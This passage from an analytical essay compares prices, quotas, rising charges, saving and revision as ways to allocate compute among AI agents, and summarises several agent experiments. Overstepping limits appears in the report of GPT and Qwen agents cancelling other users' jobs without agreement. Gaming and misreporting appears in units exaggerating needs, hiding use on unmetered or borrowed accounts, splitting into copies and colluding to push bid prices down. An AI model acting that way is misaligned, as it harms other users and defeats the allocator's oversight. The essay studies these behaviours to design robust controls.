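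These budgets are closer to quotas than to prices. An agent that must finish a task within its budget has a reason not to run out, but it may gain nothing from having tokens left over. To make it respond to a price, its developers would have to reduce its reward for each token it uses.

A quota works even on a unit that ignores charges. It needs a meter and a hard limit, which stop that unit at the same amount as one that watches its spending. The limit must be enforced. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when a team of agents shares a pool of credits that resets each day, agents that hold back soon lose out to those that don't. It cites classic work on shared resources, which found that people can sustain them with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated violations. The allocator must also set the quota without relying on what the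 unit says it needs, since a unit that wants compute for its own sake has even more reason to exaggerate.

Neither a quota nor a price restrains a unit that can get compute some other way. If a case A unit finds an unmetered source, it will use 50 thousand hours a day in total, whether its official quota is 32 thousand or its official price is 36. For example, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents* charges agents only for their own output, and not for the text their tools return, even though the model has to process that text. An agent could also run its work under another unit's account, or stop another unit's jobs to make room for its own.

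### When eagerness may not mean valuable work

So far we have assumed that the allocator knows how much appetite varies. Kang's work on robust regulation applies to an allocator that knows less. Kang's regulator doesn't know whether the keenest users of a good do more harm than the rest, so it judges each payment schedule by the lowest total benefit it could bring, after harm and production costs. A cap on purchases does best by this standard because no schedule can single out the harmful users.

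Two users who want the same amounts at every price will buy the same amounts, even if one does more harm. Under every schedule, keener users get at least as much as less keen ones. Let μ be the average harm per purchase. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the people who buy most, and average harm is μ times the largest amount anyone buys. Reducing anyone else's purchases would not lower this worst-case harm and would reduce their benefit, so the regulator charges only the cost of production for amounts below the ceiling.

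Kang also shows where to set the ceiling. Lowering it by one unit reduces the benefit to the users it restricts. The regulator should keep lowering it until that loss, averaged over all users, equals μ.

In compute allocation, a unit's private appetite for compute can take the place of harm. An allocator can see from billing records how many hours units buy at each price, but not how much of that demand reflects useful work. Suppose an organisation rents chips at a constant 36 credits an hour and has two equally common kinds of unit, both with a slope b of 2. Their purchases suggest that the first hour is worth 120 credits to the keen units and 100 to the others. The allocator also knows from past checks that appetite averages 10 credits an hour, but not which units have it.

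The organisation could charge 46 credits, the rent plus the average appetite. Keen units would then take 37 thousand hours and the others 27 thousand. Alternatively, it could charge only the rent and set a ceiling of 32 thousand hours, the best level under Kang's rule. At that price, keen units would want 42 thousand hours but the ceiling would hold them to 32 thousand, the amount the others would choose without it. The table gives the organisation's average net gain per unit, in thousands of credits a day.

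| Who has the appetite | Ideal amounts (keen units, others) | Charge of 46 | Charge of 36 with a ceiling of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the keen units | 32, 32 | 999 | 1,024 |
| All units equally | 37, 27 | 1,049 | 1,024 |
| Only the other units | 42, 22 | 1,099 | 1,024 |

In the first row, the keen units are more eager only because they want compute for its own sake. Both kinds of unit have equally valuable work, and the ceiling gives them exactly the right amount. The charge misallocates compute because it lets the keen units outbid the others.

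If the allocator knows that keen units tend to have less appetite than the others, it can rule out the first row. The worst remaining possibility is that all units have the same appetite, and a uniform charge of 46 is then the best rule. If the allocator knows instead that keen units tend to have more appetite, it has the same reason to use the ceiling as when it knows nothing.

The ceiling's advantage depends heavily on planning for the worst case. Compared with the charge, it gains 25 thousand credits in the first row but loses 25 thousand in the second and 75 thousand in the third, so an allocator that thought the three equally likely would do better on average with the charge. In applying the argument to Weitzman's problem, Kang describes the result as what a regulator would choose if it had little information and wanted the best guarantee. The worst case is also extreme, since it allows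 a few users to do any amount of harm. For goods that benefit others, Kang finds that if the benefit has a known maximum, the best policy is a subsidy with two rates. For compute, the counterpart would be a higher charge above some threshold.

Still, extreme concentration can occur in practice. Kang cites a finding that 8 percent of American drinkers account for 51 percent of drinks, and research showing that a few cars cause a large share of tailpipe pollution.

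The evidence suggests that an AI unit's eagerness to use a resource is a poor sign of valuable work. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let seven models decide when to search the web. On one set of 500 questions, a Llama model searched every time and a Mistral model never did, although searching improved the answer on 57 percent of the questions for Llama and 51 percent for Mistral. GPT-5.5 searched on 32 percent and scored 0.85 out of 1, the same as it scored without searching. With the best choice of searches, it would have scored 0.94.

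Searching also made some good answers worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, it worsened about a third of the answers that had been good without it. When Wu and colleagues limited the number of searches, the models were poor at saving them for the questions where searching would help most. A small classifier that read a model's internal activity was better than the model itself at identifying when the model needed help.

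An allocator that saw only how often each model asked to search would learn little about which one needed searches most. As far as anyone can tell, these models were misjudging their need for searches, not hoarding them. But in the formula, a unit that overrates its work by 10 credits an hour buys the same amount as one that values compute for its own sake at 10 credits an hour. The allocator can correct for either effect only if it is predictable.

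### Agents that misjudge their own costs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know how much they will need. They let five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, work without a budget on box-pushing puzzles, searches for information, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked it at every step how much more it would need, or whether it could no longer succeed.

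Every model underestimated the compute it needed more often than it overestimated it, on every kind of task. On software repairs, the models' ranges contained the true figure between 6.5 and 44.3 percent of the time. Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at predicting how much compute it would take. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

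This weakens a central argument for prices, that units know their own needs better than the allocator does. They may know more and still be wrong, and an agent that expects to succeed with a little more compute will keep paying for it. A higher price can offset the part of this optimism that agents share. The rest varies by model and task and adds to τ².

Some of the waste is avoidable. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in predicting whether it would succeed at the puzzles from 25.5 to about 90 percent. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for its resource use missed the true figure about half the time. Such training didn't transfer well between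 different kinds of tasks.

### Agents that share one budget

Without prices or individual quotas, agents can waste a shared budget even if none of them is greedy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, a shared overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. The agents could message each other, start and stop jobs, and see what everyone was using. Each researcher had told their agent how important their jobs were. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

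| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves all the researchers | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, without messages | 7% | 2% |

In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. All the jobs started automatically. Left alone, they would together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, with most of them only a third done. Somebody had to stop some jobs early so that others could finish.

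Often no agent acted during the night. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did was 66 percent in groups of 4 but only 10 percent in groups of 16. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. Larger groups also spent more on jobs that never finished, and this spending was associated with lower scores.

A hard quota would protect the other researchers from an agent like this, but not the agent's own user. If four researchers each got a quarter of the budget, one with 40 tests of 1.8 million tokens each could finish 13. If the agent ran all 40 at once, its quota would run out with every test about a third done. A price wouldn't help either if the agent never looked at its bill.

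Other agents took too much initiative. Any agent could cancel anyone's jobs, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about 4 to 7 times a night on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a night and Opus 5 agents never did. The groups usually scored higher on nights when this happened, perhaps because some of the cancelled jobs mattered less, but an allocator can't rely on that. An agent that can cancel other users' jobs can get around a quota or a price on a crowded cluster, so the allocator has to control permissions as well as amounts of compute.

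The best remedy was to add a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Every version raised scores, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, groups of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent that served everyone. This comparison somewhat favors the lead, because the single agent was only told to do its best for everyone.

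In a related test, agents competed to get software changes checked and merged before a deadline. Once Opus 5 agents knew which changes mattered most to the release manager, they did about as well without a lead as with one. Before that, they had lacked information about the value of other users' work. A good price would give an agent some of that information by showing what its tokens are worth to others, but the experiments didn't include prices.

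### Agents that bid

Agents do respond to prices when their objective includes what they pay. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share was its bid divided by the sum of all bids, so that sum set the price. The agents' instructions defined the payoff as the value of the share minus the bid. Agents that tried to maximise their immediate payoff settled on the bids that game theory predicts for selfish players.

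The agents could also learn to push the price down. In one version with two agents, an equal share was worth 1 to each agent, and each one's selfish bid was 0.5. Yao and colleagues then pointed out that if both agents cut their bids by the same proportion, they would keep the same shares and pay less. The agents did so over repeated rounds. At bids of 0.1 each, the price falls to a fifth and each agent's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

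If all bids fall in proportion, a fixed stock of chips still goes to the same units. But the price no longer reflects what compute is worth, which misleads an allocator that uses it to decide whether to rent more. With more agents, cooperation broke down when they saw only the total and not each other's bids, so an allocator that runs an auction has a reason to keep individual bids private.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a price with a fixed allocation. In it, agents working on hard mathematics problems bid at each stage for the right to act next. Some agents wrote solutions, some checked them, some improved them, and one could only submit the current answer. The group therefore spent more compute on a problem only when another agent outbid the submitting agent.

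| Rule | Problems solved | Improvements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 69.2% | 0 |
| One improvement on every problem | 70.5% | 1 |
| Two improvements on every problem | 71.8% | 2 |
| A model decides when to improve | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The auction solved more problems than a fixed two rounds of improvement did, and it used about a seventh as many rounds. Much of this gain comes from adapting the effort to the problem, which the rule in the fourth row also does, without a price. The auction beat that rule by 2.2 percentage points.

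Because ordinary language models judge their costs and chances of success poorly, Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to bid on each agent's behalf. The networks were trained to maximize profit, so they took spending into account by design. In a second test, on questions that required searching several collections of documents, a market trained with one method answered 73.4 percent correctly, while a market trained with another answered 40 percent. A single agent using the same model without a market answered 48.4 percent correctly. The second training method taught the agents to bid too little as competition grew.

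Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives the same AI units the same work under a posted price and then under fixed quotas. Gemp and colleagues fixed the effort per problem rather than the quota per unit, and their price came from bidding. The shared token budget in *Worse Together* would suit such an experiment. Its jobs have known values, so an experimenter could tell whether an agent bought more tokens because its work was more valuable or because it sought tokens for their own sake.

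## Rules that combine a price with a limit

A posted price and a quota are both charging schedules, which set what a unit pays for each amount of compute it might take. With a posted price, every GPU-hour costs the same. A quota makes hours free up to a limit, beyond which a unit cannot buy more with any number of credits. Schedules on which each extra hour costs more than the last fall between these two.

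Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argued that Weitzman's slope test matters only because he compared quotas with flat prices. If the charge can rise with use, the best schedule does at least as well as any quota, because a quota is itself one of the possible schedules.

### Charging what each hour is worth elsewhere

Suppose the marginal charge, which is the price of one more hour, follows the opportunity cost curve, 20 + kq, as in the scheme of Dasgupta and colleagues. A unit without private appetite then takes compute until

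100 + θ − bq = 20 + kq.

This equation also defines the ideal amount, so the unit takes that amount whatever θ is. In case A the marginal charge at that amount is 38 credits on a busy day and 34 on a slow one, and in case B it is 92 and 76. The slopes now affect only how fast the charge has to rise, and no longer whether charging works.

Kaplow and Shavell stress that a regulator needs little information to set such a charge. An allocator needs only the opportunity cost curve, not an estimate of the unit's needs. Overestimating those needs therefore does no harm under the rising charge, whereas it would give the unit too much compute under a quota and too little under a posted price.

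An allocator that is unsure of the opportunity cost should charge the expected opportunity cost. In case A, if that cost shifts up or down by 10 independently of the unit's needs, the loss is 20 thousand credits a day under the rising charge, 21.25 thousand under a posted price and 40 thousand under a quota.

Kaplow and Shavell thought it usually safe to assume such independence for pollution, because how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the technology for reducing it. The assumption is less safe for compute, and the charge should rise faster if a unit tends to be busy when the others are. In case A, a posted price and a quota do equally well when the correlation is 0.375. At that correlation, the best marginal charge rises by 2 credits per thousand hours instead of 0.5, and it beats both by 7,800 credits a day.

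Weitzman anticipated the objection in his 1974 paper, conceding that there was no good reason in principle to leave out a full schedule or a two-tier price. He left them out for practical reasons, since a single price or quantity is familiar and easy to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers manage to read their income tax from a table. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, give Weitzman some support. They write that regulators rarely if ever use the elaborate schemes economists propose, probably because of the complexity, although water and electricity utilities often charge in rising steps.

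Billing software can apply any schedule to compute, so the difficulty is mostly for the unit using it. At a posted price, an agent only has to judge whether the next experiment is worth 36 credits an hour. Under a rising charge, a morning experiment makes every later one that day more expensive, so the agent has to forecast its use for the whole day. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested were bad at such forecasts.

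Unlike a posted price, a rising charge also rewards a unit for splitting itself up. If a case A unit divides its work equally between two accounts, each account stays on the cheap part of the schedule. The unit takes 35.6 thousand hours instead of 32 thousand, and its total bill falls from 896 to 869 thousand credits. With a very large number of accounts, it would take almost 40 thousand hours. Agents are easy to copy, so the allocator has to bill all the copies as one unit.

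### How steep the charge should be

When the unit's private appetite varies unpredictably, a charge that follows the opportunity cost is no longer ideal, because the unit's eagerness to buy is only partly a sign of need. Let the marginal charge be

p̂ + s(q − q̂),

where p̂ is the opportunity cost at q̂ plus the average appetite, and s is the slope the allocator chooses. A posted price has s = 0, and the schedule approaches a quota as s becomes very large. With α as the unpredictable part of the appetite, the unit takes

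q = q̂ + (θ + α)/(b + s),

while the ideal is still q̂ + θ/(b + k). Write r for 1/(b + s), the strength of the unit's response. The average loss is then

(b + k)/2 × [r²(σ² + τ²) − 2rσ²/(b + k) + σ²/(b + k)²].

It is smallest when r(σ² + τ²) = σ²/(b + k), which gives

s = k + (b + k)τ²/σ².

If τ² is zero, the charge follows the opportunity cost. As τ² grows the charge gets steeper, which weakens the unit's response to its appetite and its needs alike. The gain over a quota is

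σ²/(2(b + k)) × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

The first factor is the whole loss under a quota. The second is the share of the variation in the unit's eagerness that comes from real need, and the best schedule recovers that share of the loss. The next table shows average losses, in thousands of credits a day, when σ² is 100 and τ² is 50.

| Rule | Slope of the charge in case A | Loss in case A | Slope of the charge in case B | Loss in case B |
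|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | 0 | 16.9 | 0 | 570 |
| Charge that follows opportunity cost | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Best rising charge | 1.75 | 6.7 | 3.25 | 6.7 |
| Quota | Vertical | 20 | Vertical | 20 |

In case A, the best rising charge gains 13.3 over the quota, while the posted price gains only 3.1. Uncertainty about the slopes also matters much less with a rising charge, because it gains the same 13.3 in case B, where a posted price would do very badly.

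Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), had derived a rule of the same form. In the model, a planner rewards each producer with a price per unit of output, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. With no weight on the penalty the rule is a pure price, and with a very large weight it is a quota. Weitzman concluded that a mixture of the two is normally best, and thought that practical planners had sensed this when they rewarded output while discouraging departures from the plan. In case A with τ² at 50, the corresponding total charge is

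36q + 0.875(q − 32)²,

apart from a constant. Its marginal charge is 36 + 1.75(q − 32), the same as before.

Weitzman's producers have no private appetite, but his formula allows the planner's curve to shift together with the producer's costs. A variable appetite has the same effect as an opportunity cost that tends to be high when the unit wants a lot of compute. Replacing Weitzman's coefficient for the link between the planner's curve and the producer's costs with τ²/(σ² + τ²) turns the 1978 weight on the penalty into the formula for s.

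Weitzman showed that a straight-line marginal charge is the best schedule when the shocks follow a joint normal distribution. With other distributions, a different shape can do better. Suppose θ is +10 or −10 and α is about +7 or −7. A busy unit is then always more eager for extra hours than a slow one, so the allocator can offer a choice of 28 or 36 thousand hours and charge 36 credits an hour for the extra 8 thousand. The unit buys the extra hours only on busy days, so the organisation loses nothing.

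When s differs from k, the allocator again has to estimate the unit's needs, because the schedule has to pass through the right point. If the allocator overestimates the value of the first hour by 10, the case A schedule with a slope of 1.75 leaves a surplus of 1.3 thousand hours, a third of what a quota would leave. The unit also has a reason to cause this error, because exaggerating the value of its first hour by 10 lowers the marginal charge by 5 credits at every amount.

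The allocator also needs an estimate of τ²/σ². Kang's argument for a plain ceiling applies to regulators who lack this kind of knowledge, even if they can use any schedule that Kaplow and Shavell might recommend.

### A base quota with two prices

A simpler combination uses only one amount and two prices. The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed it for pollution in 1976. As Kennedy and colleagues describe it, a regulator issues a fixed number of tradable licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a penalty price on the excess, and a firm that pollutes less receives a lower price for the licences it doesn't use.

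For compute, this means giving a unit a base quota, charging it a penalty price for extra hours, and paying it for hours it returns. In case A without private appetite, the right quota is 32 thousand hours, with a charge of 38 credits for each extra hour and a payment of 34 credits for each returned hour.

| Unit's needs | Value of its last hour at 32 | What the unit does | Credits that change hands (thousands) |
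|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36 | Keeps 32 thousand hours | 0 |
| Busy (θ = +10) | 46 | Buys 4 thousand more | Pays 152 |
| Slow (θ = −10) | 26 | Returns 4 thousand | Receives 136 |

The unit ends up with the ideal amount each time, and on both busy and slow days it is 16 thousand credits better off than if it had kept its quota. In case B the two prices would be 92 and 76.

Only the payment for returned hours reduces surplus. Without it, the unit would keep all 32 thousand hours on slow days, as it does under an ordinary quota. Selling extra hours relieves shortages on busy days but can create a surplus if the price is too low. If the price were 36 credits instead of 38, a busy unit would take 37 thousand hours, 1 thousand too many.

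The gap between the two prices plays the same role as the slope s. If the prices are equal, the rule is a posted price, and if they are very far apart, the unit stays at its quota. The gap should be wider when the unit's appetite is less predictable. With τ² at 50 and normally distributed shocks, the best prices in case A are about 29 and 43. The scheme then gains about 11.2 thousand credits a day over a quota. This is 84 percent of what the best rising charge gains, so an allocator loses little by choosing the simpler rule.

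Neither price restrains a unit that ignores charges, so the allocator should also set a hard ceiling. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, noted that a fixed price with a floor and ceiling on quantity must do better on average than a pure price or a pure quota, because both are special cases of the combination. He credited this point to Roberts and Spence.

Adding only a ceiling makes a posted price much safer. In case A at a price of 36, a unit that responds to charges never takes more than 37 thousand hours, so a ceiling at 37 thousand has no effect on days when the unit responds. On a day when the unit ignores the charge, the ceiling cuts the average loss from about 406 thousand credits to 51 thousand. The posted price then beats a quota as long as the unit ignores charges on fewer than three days in eight, whereas without the ceiling that threshold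 is about one day in 22.

### Adding trade between units

When each unit has its own schedule, a busy unit faces a higher marginal charge than a slow one. The last hour is therefore worth more to the busy unit, and moving hours to it would increase the total value of the compute. Roberts and Spence's rule removes this difference by letting units trade parts of their base quotas at a market price that stays between the allocator's two prices. Total use stays fixed unless the market price reaches one of those limits. If high demand pushes it up to the penalty price, units buy extra hours from the allocator and total use rises. If it falls to the return payment, units return hours and total use falls.

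Kaplow and Shavell describe a finer version in which each permit carries its own usage fee. For compute, the fee on the permit for the first hour would be 20 credits, and the fees on later permits would rise along the opportunity cost curve. Units trade the permits until the purchase price plus the fee is the same for every permit they use. In case B with average needs, the group uses 32 thousand hours, so a permit with a fee of 20 sells for 64 and one with a fee of 84 sells for nothing. If every unit's needs rise by 10, the group uses permits with fees up to 92 and takes 36 thousand hours, without any unit having to know what the others plan to do.

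The table shows each rule's gain or loss relative to equal quotas without resale, in thousands of credits a day. It covers the 20 units that together have the marginal value curve of case B, without private appetite.

| Correlation of needs (ρ) | Posted price | Separate rising charge for each unit | Fixed total with resale | Resale with usage fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +80 | +83 | +95 | +96 |
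| 0.1 | +42 | +63 | +85.5 | +88 |
| 0.3 | −34 | +43 | +66.5 | +73 |
| 1 | −300 | +20 | 0 | +20 |

When the units' needs are mostly independent, nearly all the gain comes from trade, and usage fees add little. When all the units are busy at once, trade achieves nothing, and only a rule that lets the total vary helps. The separate charges in the third column follow Weitzman's 1978 formula, which makes each unit's charge steeper when other units tend to be busy at the same time. Here the marginal charge rises by 2 credits per thousand hours if needs are unrelated and by 13.4 if ρ is 0.3. Roberts and Spence's rule with the best pair of prices would fall between the last two columns.

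Kennedy and colleagues compared similar rules in 30,000 simulated draws with two polluting firms. On average, a flat tax cost society 0.71 percent more than the ideal, a rising charge 0.30 percent more, and tradable licences with two prices 0.21 percent more. In the worst draw, the rising charge did best, at 2.7 percent above the ideal, compared with 5.0 percent for the licences and 12.2 percent for the flat tax. They therefore think regulators may prefer a rising charge, which needs no licence market. They add that the best licence prices depend on the distribution of the firms' costs, which a regulator would rarely know.

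The rising charge in their paper follows the same schedule for every firm, so large polluters pay more at the margin than small ones, even if cutting pollution is equally hard for both. The best common schedule is flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can see. A compute allocator must also choose between a common schedule and separate ones. Centring each unit's schedule on its expected needs avoids overcharging large units but gives every unit a reason to exaggerate its needs.

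### How units could exploit the combination

A payment for returned hours makes a large base quota more valuable. Suppose a case A unit persuades the allocator to grant it 36 thousand hours when it needs 32 thousand, and the prices stay at 34 and 38. Under an ordinary quota, the extra hours are worth 128 thousand credits to the unit, and it keeps a surplus of 4 thousand hours. With the payment, the unit returns 3 thousand of those hours, which raises its gain to 137 thousand credits and cuts the surplus to 1 thousand hours. The payment therefore makes exaggeration more profitable for the unit but much less harmful to the organisation that day.

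The incentive to ask for a larger quota also has no upper limit. Under an ordinary quota, a unit that wants compute only for its work has no use for more than 50 thousand hours on an average day. If it can return hours for payment, each hour beyond that is worth 34 credits. The allocator should therefore not pay for returns from a quota that the unit has just asked it to raise.

The payment also must not exceed the penalty price, or a unit could buy extra hours and return them at a profit. This is easy to ensure for one type of chip on one day. It is harder if the allocator sets different prices for different chips or times of day but treats the hours as interchangeable when units return them.

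Private appetite makes the payment less effective. On a slow day in case A, an appetite of 8 credits an hour is enough for the unit to keep all 4 thousand surplus hours, because the last hour is then worth 34 credits to it. An allocator that expects this appetite can raise both prices by 8. A unit with access to unmetered compute causes the opposite problem, because it can return its official hours, collect the payment and run its work elsewhere.

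The payment for returned hours should also fall as the notice gets shorter, and reach zero when nobody else could use the hours. An hour that a unit returns in the morning can go to another unit, but one that it returns a minute before it would have used it is probably wasted. A few scattered chips are probably wasted too if the only waiting job needs a large connected block. If a unit is paid the same however late it returns its spare hours, it will hold them until it is sure it doesn't need them.

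## Saving, expiry and how often the rule is revised

A unit with spare hours today may want to use them next week instead of selling them back. It can't store GPU-hours, so it can only save the right to take that many hours from other users later. Saving is possible because allocation repeats, and repetition also lets the allocator correct its price or quota.

### Moving use between days

Suppose a unit gets a quota of 32 thousand GPU-hours on each of two days. It will be slow on the first day and busy on the second, and it knows this from the start. If each day's quota expires at midnight, the unit uses all of it both times. If unused hours carry over, the unit shifts hours until the last one is worth the same on both days. In case A, that means

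90 − 2q₁ = 110 − 2q₂, with q₁ + q₂ = 64,

so it takes 27 thousand hours on the slow day and 37 thousand on the busy one. The table gives amounts in thousands of GPU-hours and total losses over the two days in thousands of credits.

| Case | Ideal amounts | Amounts under expiring quota | Loss | Amounts with saving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28, 36 | 32, 32 | 40 | 27, 37 | 2.5 |
| B | 28, 36 | 32, 32 | 40 | 12, 52 | 640 |

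With saving, the unit takes exactly what it would buy at a posted price, which is why saving does so well in case A and so badly in case B. If the unit is busy on both days or slow on both, saving changes nothing.

The longer a unit can save unused quota, the more compute it can claim on a single day. Suppose a case B unit has four slow days and then a deadline. It uses 24 thousand hours on each slow day and 64 thousand on the fifth. The last hour it uses on the fifth day is worth 78 credits to its own work but would be worth 148 elsewhere. The organisation loses 1,060 thousand credits over the five days, compared with 100 thousand if the quota expires every night.

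On a full cluster, saved hours may not be available when the units try to use them. Suppose the two case A units that share 64 thousand hours a day are both slow today and busy tomorrow. If each saves 5 thousand hours, 10 thousand go unused today, and tomorrow the units claim 74 thousand hours when only 64 thousand exist.

Saved credits avoid this problem if the allocator uses a clearing price. Each of the two units would get 1,152 thousand credits a day and could carry them over. When both are slow today and busy tomorrow, both want to spend more tomorrow, so the price settles at 26 credits an hour today and 46 tomorrow. Each unit buys 32 thousand hours on both days, and no chips are idle. If instead one unit is busy today and the other tomorrow, the price is 36 on both days, and each unit buys 37 thousand hours when it is busy and 27 thousand when it is slow. This is the best division,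 and the units could not reach it if their credits expired each night. However, the unit that is busy first needs 180 thousand credits in savings or an overdraft.

A unit with a very large stock of credits can still outbid everyone else for a day, so an allocator may want to limit savings, as Google does.

### When hours are about to expire

Shortly before a quota expires, an unused hour is worth only what the unit can do with it immediately. The unit therefore has a reason to run any job with a value above zero, even if another unit would gain much more from the chips.

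With longer periods between expiry dates, units have leftover hours less often, but the leftovers can be larger. Suppose the case A unit saves 5 thousand hours for a busy second day, but the day turns out slow. It then has 37 thousand hours, 9 thousand too many, and they expire that night. The last hour is worth 16 credits to the unit's work and would be worth 38.5 elsewhere.

By choosing the expiry date, the allocator can make a quota behave more or less like a price. If hours expire every n days, needs are independent from day to day, and the unit foresees them, the advantage over a quota that expires daily is

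(1 − 1/n) × Δ.

A 30-day quota therefore gains about 18.1 thousand credits a day in case A and loses 290 thousand in case B, almost the same as a posted price.

Saving also depends on how the allocator sets the next quota. If it bases next quarter's quota on this quarter's use, a unit that leaves hours unused will get fewer next time, so it will use them up instead, which is a form of hoarding. An allocator that wants units to save must promise not to treat savings as evidence that the quota was too big.

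### Why saving is rarely the best rule

In 2018 Weitzman extended his comparison to pollution permits that firms can save for later or borrow from the future. A regulator sets its rule at the start of a cycle with two periods and can't change it until the cycle ends. The firms know from the start what their costs will be in both periods. In the notation used here, with θ₁ and θ₂ as the need shocks on two days, the total advantages over the two days are:

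- posted price over expiring quota: (E[θ₁²] + E[θ₂²]) × (b − k)/(2b²)
- saving over expiring quota: E[(θ₁ − θ₂)²] × (b − k)/(4b²)
- posted price over saving: E[(θ₁ + θ₂)²] × (b − k)/(4b²)

E stands for the average over all possible shocks. Every line contains b − k, and the other factors can't be negative. If b is larger than k, the posted price is best, the quota with saving comes next and the expiring quota is worst. If k is larger, the order reverses, so the quota with saving is never the best of the three.

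Weitzman called this a mathematical surprise and offered only a rough intuition for it. Saving is partly like a price, because it equalises the value of the last hour of compute across days, and partly like a quota, because it fixes the total. An allocator can get more of whichever feature helps by using a pure price or a pure quota.

Saving achieves less the longer the unit's shocks last. If φ is the correlation between the unit's needs on the two days, saving captures a share (1 − φ)/2 of the price's advantage, which is half if the needs are uncorrelated and a tenth if φ is 0.8. A project that is urgent today will often be urgent tomorrow too, so saving from one day to the next may achieve little for it.

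Weitzman suggested that saving could be a compromise for a regulator who doesn't know which slope is steeper, since it avoids the worst outcomes. The running example gives little support for this. If days are independent, saving produces half the price's gain in case A and half its loss in case B. The allocator would therefore need to be 94 percent confident of being in case A to choose saving over an expiring quota. That is the same confidence it would need to choose a posted price, and an allocator that confident should post the price.

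Some of Weitzman's assumptions favour saving. He noted that in practice firms have imperfect foresight and can rarely borrow permits. Lin and colleagues found that AI agents have poor foresight too. If a case A unit learns its needs only on the day and can't borrow, saving gains 4.7 thousand credits over two days, compared with 37.5 thousand for a posted price. An allocator can let units borrow, but they would still lack foresight.

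The model also assumes that the harm to others on each day is separate, which counts against saving and may well be wrong for compute. In the case B example, the unit gives up 20 thousand hours on the first day and takes 20 thousand extra on the second. This shift loses 600 thousand credits compared with an expiring quota, but it gains 200 thousand if the other units can do their second-day work a day early without losing anything. Weitzman acknowledged in a footnote that when only the total over both periods matters, saving is always better than an expiring quota, and is the best of the three rules when k is larger than b. He thought this exception made little difference for carbon dioxide, where he favoured a fixed price anyway.

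The exception could matter a great deal for compute, because batches of experiments can often run a day earlier or later, while a model that serves customers has to respond when they ask. An allocator should let a unit save hours if the work that unit displaces can move between days, even if the usual slope test favours a quota.

### How often to revise

In 2018 Weitzman imagined that a regulator would keep the same rule for pollution for perhaps five to ten years. An organisation can revise its rule for compute every quarter, every day or every minute. The choice between prices and quotas matters less when the rule is revised more often, because the unit's needs have less time to change before the allocator can respond.

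Suppose 90 percent of a need shock carries over from one day to the next, on average. At each revision, the allocator knows exactly what the unit needed the day before and sets a price or quota for every day until the next revision. The table gives the average advantage of prices over quotas, in thousands of credits a day.

| Time between revisions | Share of variance still unpredictable | Case A | Case B |
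|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19% | +3.6 | −57 |
| 7 days | 53% | +9.9 | −159 |
| 90 days | 95% | +17.9 | −286 |

Revising more often doesn't change which rule is better here, but choosing the wrong rule in case B does only a fifth as much harm with daily revisions as with quarterly ones.

The allocator has to find out what the unit needed, which is easier under a posted price than under a fixed quota. But if units can trade their quotas, the market price shows how much they value the hours.

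Saving and revision can also work together. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2020) study permits that firms can trade over time while the government keeps updating its policy. Today's permit price then depends on what firms expect the government to do later, and so does the choice between prices and quantities. If firms predict the updates accurately and the government maximises welfare, these permits may reach the best possible outcome, while a price that stays fixed until the next revision may not.

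For example, a unit might be busy two days in a row. The allocator expects average needs on the first day, learns the unit's true needs overnight and revises its rule.

| Rule | Amounts in case A | Loss | Amounts in case B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price, then revised | 37, 36 | 1.25 | 52, 36 | 320 |
| Expiring quota, then revised | 32, 36 | 20 | 32, 36 | 20 |
| Quota with borrowing, revised as the unit expects | 36, 36 | 0 | 36, 36 | 0 |

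In the last row, the unit gets 32 thousand hours on the first day and correctly expects 40 thousand on the second. It borrows 4 thousand, so it has the ideal amount even on the day when the allocator was mistaken. A revised price can't correct the first day's purchases, because the unit has already made them at the old price.

This result depends on the unit's needs being the same on both days. If the unit were busy on the first day and average on the second, an hour should be worth 38 credits on the first day and 36 on the second in case A, but free borrowing would make the two values equal. The allocator could correct this by requiring the unit to repay about 1.06 hours for each hour borrowed.

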